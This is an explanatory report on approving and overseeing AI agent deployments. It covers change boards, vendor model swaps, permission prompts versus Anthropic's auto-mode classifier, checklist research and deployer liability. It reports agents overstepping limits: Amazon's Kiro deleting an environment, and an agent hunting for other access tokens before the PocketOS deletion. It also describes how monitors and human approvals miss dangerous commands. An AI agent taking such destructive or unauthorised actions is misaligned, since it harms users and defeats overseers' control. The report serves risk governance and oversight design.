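A board would also do better if it knew whether anyone had tried out the plan for reversing the change, how often similar changes had failed, and what other teams were changing at the same time. A board has an advantage over a tester on the last of these, because people who see every proposal can notice that two teams plan to alter the same database on the same night. According to HSF Kramer, firms told the FCA that the key risk in their high-risk projects was dependence on other projects.

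DORA recommends that change advisory boards coordinate teams and settle trade-offs between speed and business risk, while a colleague reviews each change in detail and automated tests check for faults. The colleague's review can also satisfy the requirement to separate duties.

A board reviewing the retailer's refund agent might notice that the finance department is replacing the payment system in the week of the launch. It probably wouldn't notice that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a bereavement. Reading the agent's instructions wouldn't reveal that either, so a colleague's review is less useful for an agent than for ordinary code. To find such behavior, someone has to test the agent with realistic requests.

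### When the approved agent is no longer the one running

Ordinary software on a company's own machines generally stays the same until someone there installs a new version, and the board can review the installation. An agent's vendor may replace the underlying model without any action by the deployer's staff, so nobody submits a change request to the board.

Financial firms had a similar problem before they used agents. Out-Law reports that most firms in the FCA's sample did not track changes their suppliers made. Third parties caused 18% of the IT failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those failures came from a change the third party had made.

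A deployer may have little time before a change to an agent takes effect. On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions of its coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14. In this mode, the agent no longer asks the user to approve each risky action. Instead, a separate AI classifier checks these actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

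Suppose a company on the Team plan had approved Claude Code in July on the condition that a person confirms each risky command. From August 14, new sessions would no longer meet that condition unless someone had already fixed the setting in place. A board that meets every two weeks might not have met in between. Anthropic says the classifier is safer than the average user, and it may be right, but the company would be relying on a safeguard that nobody there had assessed. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review it.

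Employees can also change an approved agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a common language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts. If an organization accepted the risk on the assumption that a person would approve each command, that assumption would be false for those sessions.

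Edits to an agent's instructions are easy to misclassify as standard changes because they are short and need no programming. But if a manager adds "be generous with loyal customers" to the refund agent's instructions, the agent may start paying claims that the policy forbids. Connecting a new tool, such as the payment system, can matter even more.

A board cannot meet about every edit, so it has to decide in advance which ones count as standard. It could let staff correct the wording of an instruction if the agent then passes the same tests as before, but require a review for a new model or tool, as the retailer's risk acceptance does. The company also needs to check that the running agent matches the one it approved. It can record the model version, instructions, tools and permission settings at approval, then use software to compare them with the live agent every day and cut off the agent's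 access if they differ. This comparison will miss a change if a vendor alters a model but keeps its name, so the company will have to rely on repeating its tests.

### Approving one action at a time

Some deployers have a person approve each action so that the agent cannot do anything important without permission, even if it has changed since the review. This works only if people read what they are approving.

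Anthropic's figures suggest that users often don't examine an agent's requests closely before approving them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%, in August 2026. As with boards, a high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous.

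Anthropic also tested approvals directly, which the studies of boards did not do. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

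Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that the result favors. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own systems may look more carefully. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the common-sense expectation that people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

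In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had taken a dangerous step beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

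One action that Anthropic designed the classifier to block closely resembles the start of the PocketOS deletion. After a login error, an agent began searching files for other access tokens instead of asking the user. A permission prompt might have saved PocketOS's database, but given these figures, the user could easily have approved the deletion.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This works only if an organization keeps such reviews rare enough for someone to read each proposal properly. The organization could also test its reviewers, including its change advisory board, by occasionally submitting a proposal with a serious fault and counting how often somebody notices.

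### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon and the press gave different accounts of the company's outages involving AI tools in the winter of 2025–26. In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

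Amazon answered that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one region and that no customers had inquired about it. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

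The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon blamed the permissions but did not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer could previously get that access without a colleague's agreement. As at PocketOS, approving the tool would not have revealed the permissions problem.

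*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that a document for a March 10 meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported, in the passage Orosz quotes, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

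Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

According to NDTV, Business Insider cited internal documents in reporting a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If the reset applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI, it would fit the wording of Amazon's denial. The denial still contradicts the Financial Times on the rule for junior and mid-level engineers.

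Such a rule might not have prevented the wiki incident. The engineer would have had to count the change as AI-assisted, even though the tool had only given advice, and the senior engineer would have had to realize that the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer with dozens of these changes to approve each day might also start approving them by habit, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. DORA advises against adding approvals after failures, because the delay leads to larger and riskier releases.

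Amazon said its systems had allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. Tighter limits on what one change can affect would have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had missed the error.

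## Whether checklists and signatures change behaviour

An approval form for an agent usually combines a pre-launch checklist with a signature. No published trial seems to have tested whether such a form makes agents safer. The best evidence on checklists comes from hospitals, where researchers compared deaths and infections with and without them. Other researchers have studied how companies handle compulsory paperwork on hiring software, and psychologists have studied what people do when they sign a statement or expect to have to justify a decision.

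### Checklists in operating rooms and intensive care

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and allergies, and everyone gives their name and role.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The complication rate fell at all eight hospitals, although at five of them the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

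Ontario provided a much larger test when its government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could be due to chance.

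The strongest of the three designs is a stepped-wedge trial from Norway, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015). The surgical units of two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order, so researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not, in the same months. Complications followed 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5% of 2,263 operations with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance.

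The Norwegian result has one serious weakness. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, the researchers left out 25.6% of the operations in the checklist group because the teams had not followed the checklist. Teams may skip it most often in emergencies, when patients are already in danger, and excluding those patients would make the checklist look better. But this would explain the whole difference in complications only if about 44% of the excluded patients had them, more than twice the rate without the checklist. The exclusions probably exaggerate the benefit but are unlikely to account for all of it.

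Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. A fourth study, *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006), followed 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, as they adopted five precautions, such as washing hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months.

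### Why the hospital results differ

In a before-and-after study, researchers can mistake a general improvement for an effect of the checklist. This may have happened to some extent in Michigan, where every unit joined the program, leaving no comparison group. When English hospitals copied the program, their infection rates also fell sharply. But *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) found that rates were already falling in units that had not yet started, and concluded that much of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

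A Scottish study, by contrast, found that deaths after surgery fell faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist. The study, described in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. The death rate after surgery was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist, and by 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals probably doesn't explain the change. However, the checklist was part of a national safety program, and other parts of the program may have contributed.

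The Ontario results are also consistent with a modest benefit. The margin of error for deaths ran from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, which rules out a drop close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, while in the four poorer ones it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

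Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete compliance with the checklist, but they were reporting on themselves to a government that published the figures. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks due before the first incision. No team completed all 13 checks, and the average was about four.

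Even in the successful study, teams often left steps out. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures and found that staff carried out all the relevant ones for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. Results from one hospital suggest one way a list might work. The share of patients there who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The list prompted staff to take a step that doctors already knew was effective but that staff had often left out.

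At another hospital, staff carried out the six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have made people more willing to speak up. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

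In the studies that found large effects, staff received training and authority along with the checklist. The eight hospitals each had a local leader, support from management and a report on their own weaknesses. In Michigan, the program gave each unit a cart stocked with the right supplies and regular reports of its infection rate. It also told staff to stop a doctor who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency, which made the checklist hard to ignore. None of the studies measured the checklist's effect separately, so nobody can say how much it would have achieved alone.

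### The bias audits that New York employers must publish

Hospital checklists address hazards that doctors understand well. Paperwork on algorithms is harder to make effective because people disagree about which systems it covers and what a good result would be. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied example.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination,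 but the city's law sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found audits for 18, notices for 13, and both for 11.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges this for itself, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 26 replied,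 and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits may also be skewed towards good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because the city can fine them up to $1,500 a day, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum in court.

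One company did change its behavior in response to the law, telling the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That protects applicants in the city from a biased tool but doesn't make the tool fairer.

A published audit can miss bias. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 bias audits the researchers could find up to November 2024. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and some tools' impact ratios could have fallen below 0.8 after accounting for the missing applicants. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Such required measures often didn't match how employers used the tools.

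Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. An audit that compares those two rates gives a ratio of 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men. Women then have a 2% chance of an interview and men an 8% chance, so the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25. The employer could complete the audit honestly without discovering this disparity.

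Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, a system the New York State Comptroller called ineffective in a December 2025 audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. Its staff had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

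The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. Repeating the students' search in a year or two would help separate the effect of the law from the effect of weak enforcement.

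A company can create the same difficulty internally if each team decides whether its own software counts as an agent. A missing approval form could then mean either that the team has no agent or that it has one and never sought approval. The central register that IMDA recommends would let the company tell which is true, provided someone outside the team decides what belongs on it.

### Work that demonstrates safety

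Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers in Australia, offer an explanation for why organizations keep doing such paperwork even when it achieves little. In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), they distinguish what an organization does in the name of safety, such as writing a risk assessment, from how safe its operations are, such as how likely a worker is to fall from a ladder. They call the first "safety work" and the second "the safety of work".

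Some safety work changes physical conditions, as when a builder puts up a guardrail. Some reassures the organization's own staff that they care about safety, and some demonstrates diligence to regulators, customers or courts. A company may need all three. Rae and Provan worry that people assume the demonstration also reduces danger and rarely check whether it does.

An agent's approval form can easily become safety work of this kind. Rating the residual risk "low" on the retailer's form may satisfy a customer's questionnaire, but it doesn't change how the agent runs. The form does make a difference if completing it leads the payments manager to set a $150 limit, because the agent can then no longer make a $10,000 refund. An auditor could test a checklist by asking what the team changed because of each item.

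*Safety Clutter* (2018), an earlier paper by Rae, Provan and colleagues, describes how useless safety work accumulates. Organizations ask for the same information twice, apply rules for dangerous jobs to harmless ones, and specify tasks in more detail than necessary. Adding an item after an incident is easy to defend, but whoever removes one may be blamed for the next incident. If a retailer used its full refund-agent checklist for a tool that books meeting rooms, its staff would learn to complete checklists without thinking.

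These papers rest mainly on observation and argument, and Rae and Provan did not measure how many accidents clutter causes. Some apparently useless paperwork may help in ways that are hard to see, for instance by making a team discuss its plan. The unexplained fall in complications at the hospital with 94% adherence is a reason to be careful about removing such paperwork.

Researchers studying AI checklists have mostly asked people what they want from one. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that a checklist could support employees who already want to raise concerns, but that much depends on the organization's culture. They did not measure whether using the checklist made AI systems fairer.

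### The claim about signing first

For several years, signing a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, instead of the bottom, seemed to make people more truthful. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported this effect. The idea was that signing first reminds people of their principles before they have a chance to lie.

In one of the paper's experiments, participants earned money for each puzzle they said they had solved. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed at the top of the form overstated their score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In another experiment, an insurance company's customers had to report how far they had driven, and driving more could raise their premium. According to the paper, customers who signed first reported about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end. Several government agencies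 adopted the practice of asking people to sign first.

The original researchers, working with others, later tried to repeat the result. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five variations with 4,559 participants and one close repetition with 1,235, none of which found an effect. It also notes that the two groups of insurance customers had started with odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart on average, which is extremely unlikely if the company had assigned customers at random.

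In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. In the experiment's insurance data, roughly as many cars had been driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had been driven more than 50,000. Real mileage is not spread so evenly, and the bloggers concluded that someone had fabricated the figures. The journal retracted the paper reporting the experiment the following month.

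The failed replication shows that moving the signature line is very unlikely to help. It doesn't show whether signing has any effect. The experiments also tempted people to lie for money about facts they knew, whereas an approver who signs for an unsafe agent may be honest but not have checked it.

The wording of a statement may matter more than where people sign it. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. By analogy, an approver might take more care over signing "I have read the 32 wrong decisions in the test" than "approved", because the first would be a lie if they hadn't read them. Nobody appears to have tested this on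 approvers.

### Expecting to justify a decision

A signature could also affect behavior by making people expect to be questioned later. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on this expectation and found that it helps only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they do not know. That person should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached the decision than in a particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

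If people know what their audience wants, they tend to take the easier course of agreeing. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defense, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. This can take a lot of effort and produce a long document, so a long approval file is poor evidence that the people who signed it thought carefully.

Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) shows why it matters when people learn they will be held accountable. Participants in the experiment read mixed evidence about a murder defendant. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify it avoided this error. Those who found out only after reading the evidence still made it, because they had already interpreted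 the evidence.

Many sign-offs put the approver in the worst of these positions. Suppose Maria Keller, the retailer's approver, first sees the form on the Friday before launch. Her team built the agent, she has told colleagues that it works, and the chief executive clearly wants it running on Monday. She knows which answer her audience prefers and has partly committed herself to it. The research predicts that she will approve the launch and then find reasons to justify her decision.

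The retailer could instead tell Keller when the project starts that the head of internal audit will question her about the test results. The head of audit should know enough about agents to notice a weak answer, and should not announce a view beforehand. This also makes the head of audit a forum in Bovens's sense, someone entitled to ask Keller about her signature. Without a forum, she has little reason to expect anybody to read the form.

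Most of the experiments behind this advice used students, who made judgments in a laboratory and expected only to discuss them for a few minutes. Keller could lose her job, which might make her more careful. It might also make her more defensive, especially if she has seen colleagues blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

### Judging the process or the outcome

A company can judge approvers by the outcomes of their decisions or by how they made them. Serious failures are so rare that a company can learn little about any one approver from outcomes, though an outcome-based standard seems fairer to the people harmed and is harder to satisfy with paperwork. If a careless approver's agents had a 4% chance of a serious incident each year and a careful approver's had a 1% chance, about 96 of 100 careless approvers and 99 of 100 careful ones would have clean records after a year, so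 a company that promoted everyone with a clean record would promote nearly all of the careless ones.

Fear of a bad outcome can also make people persist with a mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, asked participants to invest in one of two products and then told them that the one they chose was doing badly. When participants then divided more money between the products, those who expected to be judged on their decision process put less into the failing one than those who expected to be judged on results. An approver whose agent is failing faces a similar choice, because stopping the agent means admitting that the approval was a mistake.

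The evidence for focusing on process is mixed. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable in different ways. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Judging people on both preserved some of each advantage.

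Forecasters in a tournament repeatedly learn whether they were right, so they can correct their methods. An approver gets that feedback on small errors but seldom on disasters. It would make sense for the retailer to judge Keller by outcome on wrong refunds, which staff can count every week, and by process on how she prepared for a complete failure. To judge her preparation, the reviewer should ask to see the payment system reject a $200 refund. If the reviewer only reads that a limit exists, the review is just another document check, like the city's review of the 32 bias audits.

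### What an agent checklist would need

The surgical list worked best where it prompted an action that people could see, such as giving an antibiotic. Many items on an agent checklist require only an assurance. For example, it is easy to answer yes to "Is there a way to stop the agent?" without checking. The retailer could replace that question with an instruction for a shift supervisor to cut off the agent's access to payments while the assessor watches and records how long it takes. If the supervisor doesn't have the right password, the team would find out before launch.

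PocketOS would probably have answered yes to the checklist question "Are credentials secure?" If the checklist had told the company to use a test system to try every token the agent could reach, it might have found the one that could delete storage.

The following requirements combine evidence from different fields. Only the second is based on research about AI, and none comes from a trial with agents.

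| Requirement | Basis | How well it carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each item makes someone act and record the result. | The rise in timely antibiotics that Haynes and colleagues found | By inference. Doctors knew which steps prevent infection, while engineers are still learning which ones prevent an agent's failures. |
| Someone outside the team decides which software the checklist covers. | Wright and colleagues on employers that judged this for themselves | Fairly well, though a company has more power over its own teams than a city has over employers. |
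| Someone other than the owner can stop the launch over a missed item. | The Michigan program | By inference. Pronovost and colleagues did not test this rule separately. |
| Someone compares a sample of completed forms with the running system. | Levy and colleagues' observations, and the comptroller's second review | The problem carries over, since any form can be wrong. Neither source measured how much sampling improves safety. |
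| The approver knows from the start that a neutral, informed person will ask questions. | Lerner and Tetlock's review | By inference from laboratory experiments, mostly with students. |
| The list stays short, and the company removes items that never change anything. | Rae and Provan on clutter | By argument. An item may prevent a rare disaster without changing anything in most years. |

A checklist can cover only failures that somebody has thought of. Surgical checklists can draw on a long record of what goes wrong because surgeons perform the same operation thousands of times, but an agent with a new model and new tools has no such record. The retailer's list should therefore include an item with no fixed answer, such as an hour in which two employees from another department try to persuade the agent to give a refund it should refuse.

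Companies with many agents could test their own checklists as the Norwegian hospitals did, by introducing the list in one department after another, in random order. If 4% of deployments led to a serious incident and the checklist halved that rate, a company would need more than 1,100 deployments with the list and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many agents, so most would have to count something more frequent, such as wrong refunds, unauthorized actions that the payment system blocked, or faults that the checklist exposed and teams fixed before launch.

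## When the deploying organization is liable for the agent

A person harmed by an agent will usually bring a claim first against the company that was using it. The claim may rest on a contract, on the rules about who can commit a company to a deal, on negligence or on a statute. How much the company's sign-off matters depends on the type of claim. It may show that the company took care, or that it knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. In some claims, the sign-off makes no difference because care is irrelevant.

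### Promises in a contract

A customer with a contract has to show that the company broke a promise and that this caused a loss. How much the sign-off helps the company depends on what it promised. Suppose PocketOS had promised the rental firms that their bookings would be available 99.9% of the time each month. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime, so a Saturday without records would break the promise however carefully PocketOS had chosen its tools. If PocketOS had promised only reasonable care and skill, the firms would have to show that it was careless, and PocketOS could respond with a record of what it checked before giving the agent access to its systems.

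Contracts often limit what the customer can recover. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that in England these limits are subject to the ordinary controls on freedom of contract.

### Deals that the agent makes

An agent can also create obligations for the company. When a human acts for a company, the law of agency determines whether the company must honor the deal. An employee can bind the company with actual authority, which is permission from the company, or with apparent authority, which exists when the company has given an outsider good reason to believe the employee has permission. If a shop puts someone behind the returns desk, it must honor an ordinary refund that person approves, even if it privately told them to approve none.

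These rules don't fit an AI agent exactly, because a legal agent has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no human knew what the systems were doing.

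A court would therefore probably ask what the company had led the outsider to believe. Suppose the retailer's refund agent promises a customer a full refund for returning a $400 coat, although the return deadline has passed. The customer posts the coat, but the payment system rejects the refund because it exceeds $150. The customer has never seen the form that Maria Keller signed. The retailer would probably owe the money because it put the agent on its website to decide refund requests, and $400 is an ordinary price for a coat. It would have a better defense if its published terms sent large refunds to staff, or if the customer had tricked the agent into making the promise.

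A company can also adopt an unauthorized deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. To do so, it has to know the important facts and then approve the deal or behave as if it had. Suppose the retailer allows another agent only to compare suppliers' prices, but it orders 5,000 boxes. If the purchasing manager learns of the order and uses the boxes for a month before objecting, the retailer has probably ratified it. A sign-off that states clearly what the agent may buy helps staff recognize an unauthorized order and reject it in time.

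English companies have less guidance on this point. According to Whittaker, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left contract formation by AI out of its statement on liability.

### Wrong information from a chatbot

A company can be liable for a false statement even if no contract resulted from it. The best-known example is the Canadian decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline refused to pay.

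Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

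The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and it had little evidence from Air Canada about the chatbot. A company with test results and a signed approval could at least have argued that it took reasonable care. The Taskforce takes a similar view of English law. Whittaker writes that anyone who presents a chatbot as communicating on their behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

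In Germany, Google made a similar argument about checking and also lost. Its AI Overviews, the summaries displayed above search results, described a publishing house and its subsidiary as known for dubious business practices when searches included words such as "scam", according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds that Google's summary wrongly accused the publisher of running subscription scams. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google.

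Google had argued that users were responsible for checking the results, but the court rejected this and treated the overviews as Google's own content (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). German courts have generally held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone reports a clear violation, so Google lost a substantial protection for the overviews.

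Google said that the decision was not yet final and that it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims. Such an order does not depend on carelessness, so a record of careful testing would not have been a defense. Google both developed and deployed the system, and a court might treat a business that deploys another company's model differently, although readers would have the same reason to take the statements as that business's own.

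In England, a company's liability for defamation depends on whether it participated in or authorized the publication. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a company is more likely to meet this test if someone there reviews the AI's output before publication, or if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements in the course of business. But a company that skips the review may lose several common defenses, according to Whittaker. Having nobody read an agent's public posts may therefore not protect the company from liability.

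### Carelessness under English law

Without a contract, an injured person in England will usually have to prove negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement covers harm caused unintentionally. It doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive. The Law Gazette reported that English courts do not appear to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet.

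Under the statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a wrong at work, but an AI is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. The claimant therefore has to show that a person or company was careless. Matthew Lavy, one of the statement's drafters, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

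In a company that requires sign-off, that person is the approver. Keller may have been negligent if she approved the refund agent without reading test results that a reasonable manager would have read. The retailer would then be vicariously liable for her negligence because she is its employee. It could also be negligent itself if it had no sensible procedure for approving agents. Whittaker's examples of carelessness by professionals such as lawyers and doctors include choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it and failing to test its output.

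Under this rule, a company that replaces a clerk with an agent could make it harder for its customers to recover compensation. Suppose a clerk at the retailer negligently gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, who attacks the customer. The retailer is liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. If an agent discloses the address instead, the customer has to prove that somebody chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly, which is harder if the sign-off was thorough. Data protection law, which the Taskforce did not cover, may provide another claim.

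The deployer is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision. In law, an independent act can break the chain of causation, so that an earlier wrongdoer is no longer responsible for what follows. But according to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves matches with a young child who starts a fire, the child's choice to strike a match does not usually excuse the adult, and this can be true even when the child acts deliberately.

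The deployer has a better argument if the harm was unforeseeable. According to Whittaker, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless it was unforeseeable, but unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the AI was obviously dangerous. Instructions that an attacker hides in an email don't fit neatly into either category. A criminal writes them, but the deployer can foresee the attack because guidance such as Singapore's warns about it. A deployer that listed the attack in its risk acceptance would find it difficult to argue that nobody expected it.

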